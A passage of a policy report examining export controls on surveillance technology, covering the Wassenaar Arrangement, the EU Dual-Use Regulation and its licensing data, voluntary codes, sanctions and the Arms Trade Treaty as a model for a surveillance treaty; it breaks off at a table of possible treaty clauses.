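A government that cannot import a surveillance system may be able to assemble one. Security cameras made for shops and car parks are sold everywhere, and free facial recognition software can search their footage. An agency can likewise use a freely downloadable language model to translate and summarise intercepted messages. No export treaty could practically stop the sale of ordinary cameras or recall software that people have already copied.

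To turn these parts into a working city-wide system, someone has to connect thousands of cameras, build a database of faces, provide enough computing power, train the police and repair whatever breaks. Suppliers of complete packages do much of this work, and a government with few engineers would struggle to replace them.

There is little systematic evidence on how many governments have built their own systems. The closest evidence is from Beraja and colleagues, who found that countries without domestic investment in AI imported relatively more surveillance AI from China. This is consistent with the idea that governments depend on foreign suppliers when they lack local expertise, but such countries differ from others in many ways. The data end in 2021, and free AI software has improved greatly since then.

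If the idea is right, export controls would most affect governments with little technical capacity, particularly if the controls covered installation, maintenance and software updates as well as the original sale. They would have much less effect on a repressive government with a strong technology industry, which could build its own system and later sell it to others.

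## What happened when the Wassenaar Arrangement took on surveillance technology?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Between 2012 and 2019, its members agreed to require licences for five kinds of surveillance tool. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, calls the 2013 additions the most concrete attempt so far to regulate commercial spyware. Governments have refused a fair number of sales under these controls. But the members have never listed facial recognition, and an argument over one definition delayed American controls on spyware until 2021.

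### From COCOM to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of sensitive technology to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, which had 17 members and no treaty. In April 1993, the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's purchases of advanced technology. That November, COCOM's members began negotiating a replacement, which became the Wassenaar Arrangement. They closed COCOM in March 1994 and agreed on the new body in December 1995, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

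The Arrangement has grown from 33 states to 42, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of its secretariat. Russia, once a target of the embargo, is a member. The Arrangement names no adversary. It aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and the technology that supports them anywhere in the world.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members keep two lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods. Any member can propose a change, but all must agree to it, and each government then applies it through its own law. NTI's profile contrasts Wassenaar with COCOM, where any member could veto a change to the lists, because Wassenaar governments can decide for themselves whether to follow what the group has agreed. But a single Wassenaar member can still keep an item off the list by withholding its agreement, as Russia has done.

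Members have much less say over one another's sales. When a government refuses a dual-use licence for a buyer outside the group, it informs the others, but any of them may still approve the same sale. Wassenaar guidance recommends that governments consider the risk of human rights violations before licensing weapons. Bromley and Maletta point out that the guidance makes no such recommendation for dual-use goods, which include spyware.

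Greece and the United States took opposite views of the spyware company Intellexa. In 2022 the Greek government admitted that it had licensed the company to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. The next year the United States put Intellexa on a trade blacklist because its products had been used to break into information systems. Greece had broken no rule of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not based on a treaty and has no inspectors or penalties.

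The shared list is still useful because it gives officials in dozens of countries the same technical description of a product. At least 22 countries outside the Arrangement also apply the list.

### The surveillance entries

After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners reported that Western companies, including Amesys of France, Gamma International and Hacking Team, had sold surveillance tools to governments in the region that tortured and jailed their opponents. Human rights groups then campaigned for export controls.

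Surveillance tools fit awkwardly on the Wassenaar dual-use list. Its criteria call for "major or key elements" of military capabilities, whereas the campaigners were worried about police and intelligence agencies. Bromley and Maletta note that "single-use" would describe these tools better, since they have no civilian purpose. Korzak says that the 2013 entries brought human rights into the Arrangement's work for the first time.

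The members began in 2012 by adding equipment for intercepting or jamming mobile phones to the control list. The entry covers devices that imitate a phone mast and equipment that sets up fake Wi-Fi hotspots to spy on people who connect to them.

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement's member states added systems for monitoring internet traffic to their control list. A system falls under this entry only if it analyses the traffic, extracts and indexes the contents, searches them using personal details such as a name or email address, and maps the relationships between people. Some internet companies use similar equipment to manage their networks or target advertisements, so the entry exempts systems specially designed for marketing or for measuring the quality of a connection.

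The other 2013 entry concerns spyware. It defines "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, in order to extract or change data or take control of the device. The entry requires a licence for the systems that generate this software, deliver it to a target and command it once there, but not for the software itself.

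This matches the way companies sell spyware. A police force buys a system that produces a copy of the spyware for each target, installs it remotely and collects the results. Controlling the copies would also have had absurd results. A journalist who crossed a border with an infected phone would have exported intrusion software, and so would an antivirus analyst who emailed a captured sample to a colleague abroad. However, the members also put the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software on the control list, which brought back much of the problem.

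In 2019 the members added two more entries. One covers software that police and intelligence agencies use to analyse communications data obtained from phone and internet companies. The other covers forensic tools that bypass a device's lock and extract its raw data. NTI's profile lists no further surveillance entries up to 2023, and the changes announced since then include none.

### The argument over intrusion software

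The security researcher Sergey Bratus and three co-authors warned in October 2014 that the new definitions put their field at risk. The definitions describe techniques that people use both to attack computers and to defend them.

In penetration testing, for example, a bank may hire a firm to find out whether criminals could break into its network. The firm uses tools that evade the bank's antivirus software and take control of its computers, as the definition describes. Researchers were also concerned about vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a product reports it to the manufacturer. The report may include working code that proves the flaw is real. Sending that code from Canada to a manufacturer in California is an export, and if the finder had to wait for a licence, everyone who used the product would remain exposed until it arrived.

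On 20 May 2015 the US Department of Commerce published a draft rule to put the 2013 entries into American law. Companies, researchers and some non-governmental organisations objected that it was far too broad. Kim (2021), a legal study of the Wassenaar surveillance controls, cites critical papers from Google and Microsoft, and a January 2016 hearing of two congressional subcommittees. Nearly all the criticism concerned intrusion software rather than the entry on internet monitoring, perhaps because the latter covers a narrow group of products that few researchers use.

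According to Korzak, the US government announced before the end of 2015 that it would not go ahead with the draft. In March 2016 it acknowledged that the Wassenaar members needed to renegotiate the text. They revised it in 2016 and again in 2017, when they added notes stating that the controls do not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The United States adopted the amended controls in 2021, eight years after the members had first agreed on them. It also created an exemption that lets companies send items for legitimate security work to most countries without a licence.

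The EU had adopted the 2013 entries in late 2014 without a comparable dispute, so the wording alone cannot explain the American reaction. The United States had a large security industry that could organise quickly, and Korzak describes its opposition as impressive. These objections overshadowed the original concern about human rights in the American debate for several years.

The 2017 notes do not mention penetration testing tools, or software flaws and exploit code that people sell rather than report. Some governments appear to use the entry to control the more advanced versions of both. That may be reasonable, since an attacker can repurpose a powerful testing tool, but it means a security company can face different rules in different member countries.

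### Implications for defining AI surveillance

Negotiators trying to list AI surveillance technology would face the same difficulty. If they defined it by technique, such as software that identifies people from images of their faces, they would also cover face-unlock phones, photo albums that sort pictures by person, and much university research. The companies that make these products are at least as influential as the security firms that defeated the 2015 rule.

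A definition could instead depend on the manufacturer's purpose in designing the product. The United States tried this in July 2024, when it proposed a licence requirement for facial recognition products "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". That wording would not affect phone makers. But a company could market much the same system to shopping centres for counting customers, then sell it to a police force without changing the software. The 2019 entry on communications monitoring also depends on purpose, but it is easier to apply because only police and intelligence agencies want the product.

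General-purpose AI models fit even less well. If an agency sorts intercepted messages with an ordinary language model, the developer can truthfully say the model was not designed for surveillance. Likewise, a model that can write working exploits generates intrusion software in the everyday sense, but if its developer built it to write all kinds of code, it would probably fall outside an entry on specially designed systems.

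The alternative is to control the end use. A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or is told of a forbidden end use. The EU adopted one for surveillance tools in 2021. Such a rule avoids having to define the technology, but officials must do much more work than with a list to find out what each buyer intends to do.

Technical thresholds can also be too narrow and go out of date quickly. The Wassenaar entries apply only to products that meet detailed specifications, and journalists have reported that companies sold forensic tools that fell just outside them. An entry on facial recognition might, for example, specify how many faces a system can search each second. Software improves so quickly that ordinary commercial products would soon exceed that number, and all the members would have to agree to change it.

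Negotiators can write a workable definition, as the entry on internet monitoring shows. But they took four years to fix the spyware entry, and did so because people outside government objected. Negotiators would probably save time by showing a draft to researchers and companies before agreeing on it, though this would give opponents an early chance to organise.

### Licences and refusals

The best evidence of what the controls have achieved comes from the EU, which applies the Wassenaar entries through its own list. Bromley and Maletta collected its figures on licences for surveillance tools:

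| Year | Mobile interception | Internet monitoring | Intrusion software | Other surveillance tools | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 98 | 10 | 7 | – | not available |
| 2016 | 111 | 3 | 25 | – | 17 |
| 2017 | 168 | 8 | 16 | – | 34 |
| 2018 | 127 | 20 | 13 | – | not available |
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | 8 | – | 81 |
| 2020 | 24 | 3 | 10 | – | 32 |
| 2021 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 35 |
| 2022 | 216 | 16 | 20 | 36 | 37 |

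The figures for 2022 count applications rather than licences, which explains at least part of the jump that year.

Governments do refuse sales. In 2019 they issued 81 refusals and 44 licences. For intrusion software, they issued 13 refusals and 16 licences in 2017, so they turned down nearly half of the cases they decided, a high rate for a control that leaves every decision to national discretion. The figures exclude companies that did not apply because they expected a refusal.

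It is much harder to say how many people the refusals protected. The totals do not identify the buyers, and some buyers who were refused may have bought a similar product elsewhere. Some licences for intrusion software may have been for penetration testing tools. Also, only 14 of the 27 EU member states supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022.

Part of the trade appears to avoid the controls. At least 15 companies in the EU make digital forensic tools, but the figures for 2021 and 2022 together include only two licences or applications for them. Bromley and Maletta think many of these tools may not meet the specifications in the list.

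No comparable figures exist for the Arrangement as a whole, because it does not require its members to publish anything. Britain and Switzerland release enough detail to identify licences for surveillance tools, and Switzerland also reports its refusals. The United States publishes only its largest categories of dual-use exports. An August 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on its licensing, but the public will see only aggregate statistics. Korzak argues that nobody can judge the controls properly until governments collect and release this information.

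A government that refuses a licence may also have to defend its decision in court. This is harder with surveillance tools than with weapons because surveillance tools cause harm less directly. A phone interception system, for example, may only help the police find the person they later torture. Switzerland dealt with this in 2015 by ordering officials to refuse a licence whenever they have reason to believe that the final recipient will use the goods for repression. Any Wassenaar member could adopt the same test without the others' agreement.

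### Gaps in membership

Companies can also avoid the controls by moving. After the members agreed on the 2013 spyware entry, FinFisher reportedly transferred its work on the FinSpy spyware to offices in countries outside the Arrangement. Other companies stayed and applied for licences. One European manufacturer of internet monitoring systems even saw an advantage in export controls, because its government might then give it more political and economic support.

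A company may not need to move to avoid export controls. It can keep its spyware on its own servers and give a foreign customer access over the internet, without the customer ever downloading it. Governments have not settled how export controls apply to this kind of access.

The most important countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement are Israel and China. Bromley and Maletta found 188 makers of covert surveillance tools, 21 of them in Israel and 10 in China. Israel applies the Wassenaar list through its own law, but according to Korzak, its controls on intrusion software are weaker than those in the 2013 text. China's absence would matter more if facial recognition were added to the list, because China is the largest exporter of AI surveillance systems. A Wassenaar control on those systems would have restricted China's competitors and left China free to take their customers.

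Kim argued in 2021 that the Arrangement was becoming less important for surveillance technology because the United States, China and the EU were each developing export laws to suit their own aims. Competition with China drove the American reforms, while the EU gave more weight to human rights.

Russia, which has 11 of the 188 companies, is a member of the Arrangement. In principle, it applies the same controls as the other members, but it can also veto new ones. The United States has imposed sanctions on some Russian makers of interception systems.

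### The Russian veto and the latest plenary

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the dual-use list, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Arrangement's members still agreed on new controls for supersonic flight and submarine propulsion in late 2022 and for high-performance electronics a year later. But a Russian veto kept several more items off the list in 2025, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from SIPRI's 2026 yearbook.

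Other members have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and several other EU states drew up national control lists for emerging technologies. Some had already used such lists to control surveillance technology. Germany and Spain, for example, control a type of system missing from the Wassenaar list, which phone and internet companies use to store records of their customers' communications. The EU publishes a compilation of these national lists, most recently in July 2026. Any member state can then require a licence for an item on another's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

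The EU later went further and added blocked items to its common list. The European Commission normally updates the list to match decisions by Wassenaar and similar regimes, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but Russia had prevented a decision. So the member states promised to control the additional items anyway, in part as members of the Arrangement. All 27 had done so by 23 May 2025, according to the Commission's explanatory memorandum (European Commission, 2025), and their commitments allowed the Commission to add the items that September.

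The EU used the same method again in its 2026 update, announced on 14 September, which combined decisions by the regimes with further commitments by member states. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists chipmaking equipment, advanced computing chips and several industrial materials among the additions, but no surveillance tools. The EU published the final text on 19 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters.

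This shows that willing governments can act together without Russia. Their controls may also spread, because 21 countries, including Serbia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have built the EU's list into their own laws. But these countries would have to keep updating their lists as the EU adds items, and the further governments depart from the Wassenaar text, the more an exporter's obligations will depend on where it is based. The governments that adopted the blocked items had also already discussed them in the Arrangement, and they have not got that far with facial recognition.

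The most recent plenary with a published outcome took place in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no change to the surveillance entries. It reports updates to entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. South Korea chairs the Arrangement in 2026, and the next plenary is due in Vienna this December. No outcome was public as of 5 December 2026.

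## Have EU law and voluntary codes done better?

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation is the closest thing to binding international law on surveillance exports. It took effect on 9 September 2021 and applies directly in all 27 member states. Unlike members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, these states cannot ignore items on the common list. The regulation also lets governments stop sales of unlisted surveillance tools. But each government still decides which sales to allow, and some have approved exports to countries whose authorities spy on journalists and dissidents.

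### Which products the regulation covers

Exporters need a licence for the surveillance tools on the EU's common list, which copies the Wassenaar entries. They can also need one for an unlisted product if it is a "cyber-surveillance item". *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines this as a dual-use item "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from computer or telecommunications systems.

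A product meets the "specially designed" test in the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) if it was developed mainly for covert surveillance, even if it has other uses. Surveillance is covert if people cannot reasonably expect it, and so cannot avoid it or change their behaviour. Products with purely commercial uses, such as billing, marketing or network security, fall outside the definition.

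Facial recognition is not on the common list, and whether it counts as a cyber-surveillance item depends on the product. Software that analyses stored video may qualify, but only if its developer designed it mainly for covert surveillance. Cameras that film people in public spaces do not qualify, because they do not collect data from information or telecommunications systems. A complete system that combines cameras with AI could qualify. The member states and the Commission decide doubtful cases one at a time in an expert group.

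The requirement that surveillance be covert lets the exporter of a "safe city" system argue that it needs no licence, since residents can see the cameras. The Council's guidelines partly address this, because filming in public can still count as covert if the operator uses the images for a purpose that people do not know about. A sign announcing cameras for traffic safety, for example, would not warn demonstrators that police software will match their faces to a database. But a repressive government could disclose the face matching on the sign, which would weaken the case for requiring a licence.

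### The catch-all control

EU law already had three catch-all controls before 2021. According to SIPRI, they applied to unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, have a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or become parts for illegally exported military equipment. Article 5 of the new regulation added a control on cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and the laws of war.

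If a national authority tells an exporter that an item is or may be intended for such a use, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter itself learns that the item is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The exporter need not report a mere suspicion, but member states may pass stricter laws that require a licence whenever it has grounds for one.

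A company might try to avoid finding out how a buyer will use its product. The Council's guidelines don't let it do nothing, because exporters must screen their transactions, but the guidelines only encourage the specific checks. These include asking about the intended use, studying the country's human rights record, and considering whether the buyer might pass the product on. Warning signs include advertising that promotes covert surveillance and reports that a similar product has been misused.

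According to *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch's report on how the regulation works in practice, Germany's licensing office warns exporters that wilfully looking away may count as knowledge. Even so, a company that investigates thoroughly may lose a sale, and officials will struggle to prove that another company investigated badly.

Member states can also make a common rule for unlisted products if all of them agree that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence. The Commission then publishes a notice to exporters across the EU. One member state can therefore block a common rule, just as one participating state can block a new Wassenaar entry, although any member state can still impose the requirement on its own exporters.

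The regulation also leaves a gap for intermediaries. Its catch-all controls on brokering and technical assistance cover the weapons-related and military uses in the older rules, but not repression. A broker in the EU who arranges a spyware sale between two non-EU countries may therefore need no licence under EU law, even if the broker knows the buyer jails journalists.

### Who decides on a licence

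The authority in the exporter's home country makes the decision, and its licence is valid throughout the EU. It must consider human rights, the intended use and the risk that the product will end up with someone else, but it does not have to refuse a licence when the risk is high. The Common Position of 2008, a separate EU rule on arms exports, does require refusal where there is a clear risk of internal repression, but the regulation makes the Common Position only one of the considerations that governments must weigh.

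Governments tell one another which licences they have refused. Before granting a licence, an authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale and, if so, consult that state. The authority can still approve the sale, but it must then explain its decision to the other member states and the Commission.

EU governments now refuse few applications to export cyber-surveillance items. In 2024 companies made 320 applications covering 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. Governments issued 293 licences and 13 refusals that year, compared with 330 licences and 20 refusals in 2023, and 37 refusals in 2022.

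These figures do not suggest that the 2021 regulation has made governments stricter, although they again leave out companies that did not apply because they expected a refusal.

### What Human Rights Watch found

Article 26 requires the Commission to report publicly each year on applications to export cyber-surveillance items, including the type of item, the member state, the destination and the decision. Under guidelines it issued in January 2024, the Commission reports the number of applications for each type of product, lists the destinations separately, and gives decisions only as EU totals. Readers can see that companies applied to export spyware and that a certain country was a destination, but not whether the spyware was meant for that country.

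In research conducted between November 2024 and February 2026, Human Rights Watch tried to recover the missing connections by asking the licensing authorities of all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission. Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden provided documents. Authorities in six other countries and two Belgian regions said they had reported no such exports. The remaining 12 requests failed, including those to France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the EU's largest exporters of these tools.

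Bulgaria's figures, which cover licences rather than applications, show that it allowed the export of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Security researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani authorities' use of such tools against journalists and civil society. Poland's records for 2023 contained applications for only one type of product and no refusals, which indicates that it licensed interception systems for Rwanda. Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

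The records show that both governments approved sales to countries with well-documented histories of abusive surveillance, but neither case proves that a buyer used the exported product for abuse. The records include no company or product names, and the Polish data do not identify the Rwandan buyer. Circles, an affiliate of the Israeli company behind Pegasus, is registered to export from Bulgaria, but Human Rights Watch found no evidence in the data that its products went to Azerbaijan.

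Bulgaria's economy ministry replied that it has a policy of "zero tolerance for abuses" but would not discuss the Azerbaijani exports, citing commercial secrecy. Poland's ministry said that several agencies assess the human rights risks of such exports and had found none in this case. That finding is hard to reconcile with Rwanda's record, unless Poland had reassuring information about the buyer that it has not disclosed.

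The definition of cyber-surveillance items can keep exports out of the records, as happened in Sweden. The Swedish company MSAB makes tools that bypass a phone's passcode and extract its data. Commercial trade data show that it exported them to India every year from 2023, yet Sweden reported no applications for cyber-surveillance items in 2023. The Swedish authority explained that such tools may fall outside the controls if their makers did not specially design them for covert surveillance. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had misused MSAB's products.

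Like the governments that refused, the Commission declined to release the data it held. It also gave the Netherlands and Slovenia wording for their refusals, and both copied it almost exactly. The Netherlands withheld its records even though a version of them was already on a ministry website.

In a reply quoted in Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary of the investigation, the Commission said that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports". It defended splitting up the data by saying that few companies export these items, so more detail could identify them. The regulation's preamble partly supports this defence, as it warns that publication could jeopardise commercial confidentiality and help foreign suppliers take sales that a member state had refused.

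The confidentiality argument has some merit, because someone who learns that a small country exported interception equipment may be able to guess the company. But the concern about foreign suppliers applies to refusals, so it cannot justify hiding which technology a government has approved for which country. Human Rights Watch argues that statistics without company names are not confidential under EU law, and that Article 26 was plainly meant to let readers see product and destination together. This seems the better reading, because the article lists those facts side by side and has no provision for separating them.

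### The Commission's evaluation

The European Commission began evaluating the whole regulation in June 2026 (*Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports*, 2026). Yang (2026) reported in *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review* that the review would cover controls on surveillance technology and that the Commission also wanted better and more timely data from member states.

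The evaluation may not lead to stricter controls. *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, says it will also examine whether the rules have minimised burdens on legitimate trade and made European industry more competitive. The Commission's consultation of specialists closed on 11 September 2026. The deadline for the wider public was 15 October, according to *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, from the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. The Commission must report its main findings to the European Parliament and the member states, but the regulation does not oblige it to propose changes.

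### The voluntary codes

The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021. It produced the voluntary code of conduct of March 2023. Signatories promise to consider human rights when they review exports of dual-use technology that buyers could use for serious abuses. They also promise to share information about the risks and to encourage companies to investigate their customers.

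The code could cover more technology than the EU's definition, because it does not require surveillance to be covert. But it has little effect on facial recognition, for which most governments require no export licence. The original signatories included Bulgaria, France, Germany, Japan and Britain. Israel, Italy and India, where most known spyware makers are based, were not among them, nor was China.

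Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the market in commercial hacking tools, including spyware. It treats governments as customers as well as exporters. More than 20 states endorsed its code of practice for states in April 2025. They promised to set legal limits on their own agencies' use of these tools, supervise that use, choose responsible suppliers and control exports. Israel and India were again not among them. The process does not cover facial recognition, so it would do little to control the products that depend most on AI.

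By September 2025, 43 states had promised through these and similar initiatives to use export controls against transfers of surveillance tools that might enable abuses, according to Bromley and Maletta. Those states are home to 68 per cent of the 188 manufacturers in Bromley and Maletta's survey. Bromley and Maletta see the initiatives as places where governments can draft guidelines and exchange confidential information now that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have difficulty agreeing on new controls.

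There is little public evidence that the codes have changed what governments license. Neither code makes signatories publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a signatory has ever blocked a sale because of its promise. Even if a questionable export became public, a signatory could say it had considered human rights and found no serious risk, much as Poland did over Rwanda.

### Sanctions and visa bans

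Sanctions can work without the cooperation of the country where a spyware company operates. The EU has mostly aimed them at buyers, restricting exports of certain surveillance equipment to Belarus, Iran, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela. The United States has also aimed them at suppliers. In November 2021 it put NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, on a trade blacklist that requires American firms to get a licence before supplying it with technology. In March 2024 it imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa and its founder, Tal Dilian. These freeze any assets they have in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them.

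The US government has put pressure on spyware vendors as a customer and on individuals through visa bans. In March 2023 President Joe Biden prohibited federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used for repression. In February 2024 the State Department adopted a policy of denying visas to people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware, and it applied the policy to 13 people that April.

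These measures can frighten investors and make it harder for a company to buy software or hire staff. But they usually come after the harm, and the government that imposed them can lift them at any time.

American policy has become less consistent since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That April the State Department said the United States would join the Pall Mall code. But in August the immigration enforcement agency ICE revived a $2 million contract with the spyware maker Paragon, a contract the Biden administration had suspended for review. On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the company, but it kept its sanctions on Dilian. NSO Group also remained on the trade blacklist at the end of 2025, though American investors had taken control of it that autumn.

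Bromley and Maletta suggest that the EU could take the lead if the United States steps back. The EU has the legal powers to do so, but would first have to persuade its members to apply its existing rules in similar ways.

### What legal force has added

Unlike the voluntary codes, the EU regulation obliges 27 governments to require export licences for the same products and gives them a common legal basis for stopping sales of unlisted ones. The reporting duty in Article 26 also gave Human Rights Watch a legal standard for judging the Commission, whereas signatories of the 2023 code have no comparable reporting duty.

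The regulation requires little more than the codes do on the most important decision, whether to refuse a risky sale. A government must consider human rights but may still approve the export, so Bulgaria and Poland may have complied fully. The Arms Trade Treaty is stricter, since it forbids certain arms exports when there is an overriding risk of serious violations.

The EU also has stronger enforcement than most treaties could offer, because the Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law. But a court cannot easily correct a decision that the law leaves to national judgement, and nobody can challenge a licence they do not know about. The uneven results therefore come at least partly from how the EU wrote and interpreted the rule, and making a similar rule binding on more countries would not fix them.

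## What could a binding treaty on surveillance exports look like?

A surveillance export treaty would have to tell governments when they must refuse a sale, which EU law does not do. The closest model is the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), the first global treaty on the trade in conventional weapons. It combines absolute bans with a risk test, and 118 states have joined it. But the largest arms exporter has not, and nobody has yet shown how far the treaty has reduced harmful sales.

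### How the Arms Trade Treaty works

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, as well as ammunition and parts. It does not cover surveillance tools. Each party must keep a national control list and license exports.

Article 6 forbids a party from approving a transfer that would violate a UN Security Council embargo or another treaty it has joined. It also forbids a transfer if the party knows at the time that the buyer would use the weapons to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. No benefit can outweigh these bans, but it is hard to prove that a party knew, because buyers rarely disclose such plans.

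For all other exports, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess case by case whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate terrorism, organised crime, or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The state must also look for ways to reduce these risks, such as a joint programme with the buyer's government. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export.

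The Arms Trade Treaty does not define "overriding". One government could take it to mean a serious risk, while another could ask whether the risk outweighs the sale's contribution to peace and security. SIPRI's *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2021) explains that parties have had to work towards common interpretations because the flexible wording lets them reach different results.

A surveillance treaty that copied Article 6 word for word might ban very little. Article 6 concerns weapons "used in the commission of" atrocities, but a camera system, unlike a rifle, usually helps someone commit a crime by other means. Article 7 also covers exports that "facilitate" violations.

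The ATT also encourages, but does not require, exporting states to reassess a licence when new information emerges after a sale. An exporter cannot disable a rifle from abroad, but companies often support and update surveillance systems for years, so revoking a licence could still end that support.

Each party must report its arms exports and imports every year by 31 May. It may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

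### Who has joined, and who reports

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. According to Abramson's *Special Report* for the Arms Control Association, a diplomatic conference had failed to agree on a text only days earlier. Supporters of a surveillance treaty could also take their text to a General Assembly vote, which would avoid the consensus rule that has held back the talks on autonomous weapons. States that dislike the result can stay out, but they may join later, as China did in 2020 after abstaining in 2013.

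By 24 August 2026 the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) had 118 parties, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on that month's conference. The United States, one of those 25, gave notice in July 2019 that it does not intend to join. Russia and India have not signed, according to the news service 360info.

Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, counts 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters as parties. But they supply only about 43 per cent of the world's arms exports, while states that have signed but not ratified supply nearly half. Most of the latter share comes from the United States, which accounted for 42 per cent of global exports in 2021–25, far ahead of France (9.8 per cent) and Russia (6.8 per cent), according to SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026).

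Reporting has declined. Parties have filed 87 per cent of the annual reports due for 2015, but 69 per cent of those for 2024 and 61 per cent so far for 2025 (Nijs 2026, *Status of Reporting*). The comparison exaggerates the fall, because parties have had ten years to send in late reports for 2015. The share of reports filed by the first conference after the year they cover fell from 72 per cent for 2015 to 54 per cent for 2017, and has since stayed between 54 and 64 per cent.

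Parties withheld 31 per cent of their 2024 reports from the public, up from 8 per cent for 2015. Other reports are missing, so the public can read fewer than half of those due for 2024, compared with about four fifths for 2015. A surveillance treaty with a similar clause would probably lead to even less disclosure, since governments are usually more secretive about intelligence equipment than about tanks.

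### Has it changed the arms trade?

The Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10* (2024) credits the treaty with leading many governments to adopt or reform export laws. But it finds no clearly observable progress in reducing human suffering, and no meaningful way to hold parties accountable within the treaty's official processes. It also finds little work on measuring the treaty's effects. In August 2026 the ATT Research Consortium launched *Evaluating the Impact of the Arms Trade Treaty*, which it describes as the first comprehensive review of the treaty's influence.

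Critics say that some members have not changed their behaviour. Bromund and Mosley (2023), in *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, argue that China joined to win approval abroad and never intended to change its exports. They wrote for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that opposes the treaty. Trade volumes cannot show whether members have changed their behaviour, because the treaty restricts who may buy weapons rather than how many a country sells. Testing the claim would require records of individual export decisions, including refused sales.

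The treaty does give states a place to challenge one another. During 2025 its parties discussed arms transfers to Israel and weapons reaching the war in Sudan, according to SIPRI. There is no comparable global forum where a government might have to defend its licences for surveillance exports.

### Proposals from UN experts

In August 2021, a month after journalists revealed how governments had used Pegasus, independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council called for a global moratorium on the sale and transfer of surveillance technology until states had rules to protect human rights. A moratorium would be much simpler than judging each buyer, but it would halt sales to police forces that work under proper court supervision. Few governments are likely to agree to one. Bromley and Maletta report that governments see tools for breaking into devices as necessary for national security.

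In 2018, Joseph Cannataci, then the UN special rapporteur on privacy, circulated a draft legal instrument on government surveillance. It would mainly have bound states to limit their own surveillance by law, and it proposed international warrants for data held abroad. The draft therefore dealt directly with the abuse that export controls can only try to prevent indirectly. But governments would have had to accept limits on their own intelligence agencies, and they never opened negotiations on the draft.

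In April 2023 Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, proposed what Bromley and Maletta describe as legally binding standards that would make spyware comply with human rights by design. States would allow only products with built-in protections, such as a permanent record of everything the operator does. Some interception equipment already has built-in limits. Ericsson, for example, designed its system to restrict how many people an operator can intercept at once, which would prevent mass surveillance but not the targeting of an individual journalist.

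Bromley and Maletta made a more modest proposal in 2025. They want states to make a global commitment to control spyware exports, perhaps through a new UN body on information technology, and to agree on minimum standards for publishing licence data. This would bring in more countries and make more information public, but it would not require any government to refuse a sale.

### Possible clauses

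A treaty could combine the ATT's structure with limits on product design and stronger duties after the sale. Its main clauses might read as follows:

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This treaty applies when a company supplies a police, military or intelligence body, or anyone acting for one, with products or services for identifying, tracking or profiling people or collecting their communications. Supply includes brokering, re-export, remote access, maintenance and updates. |
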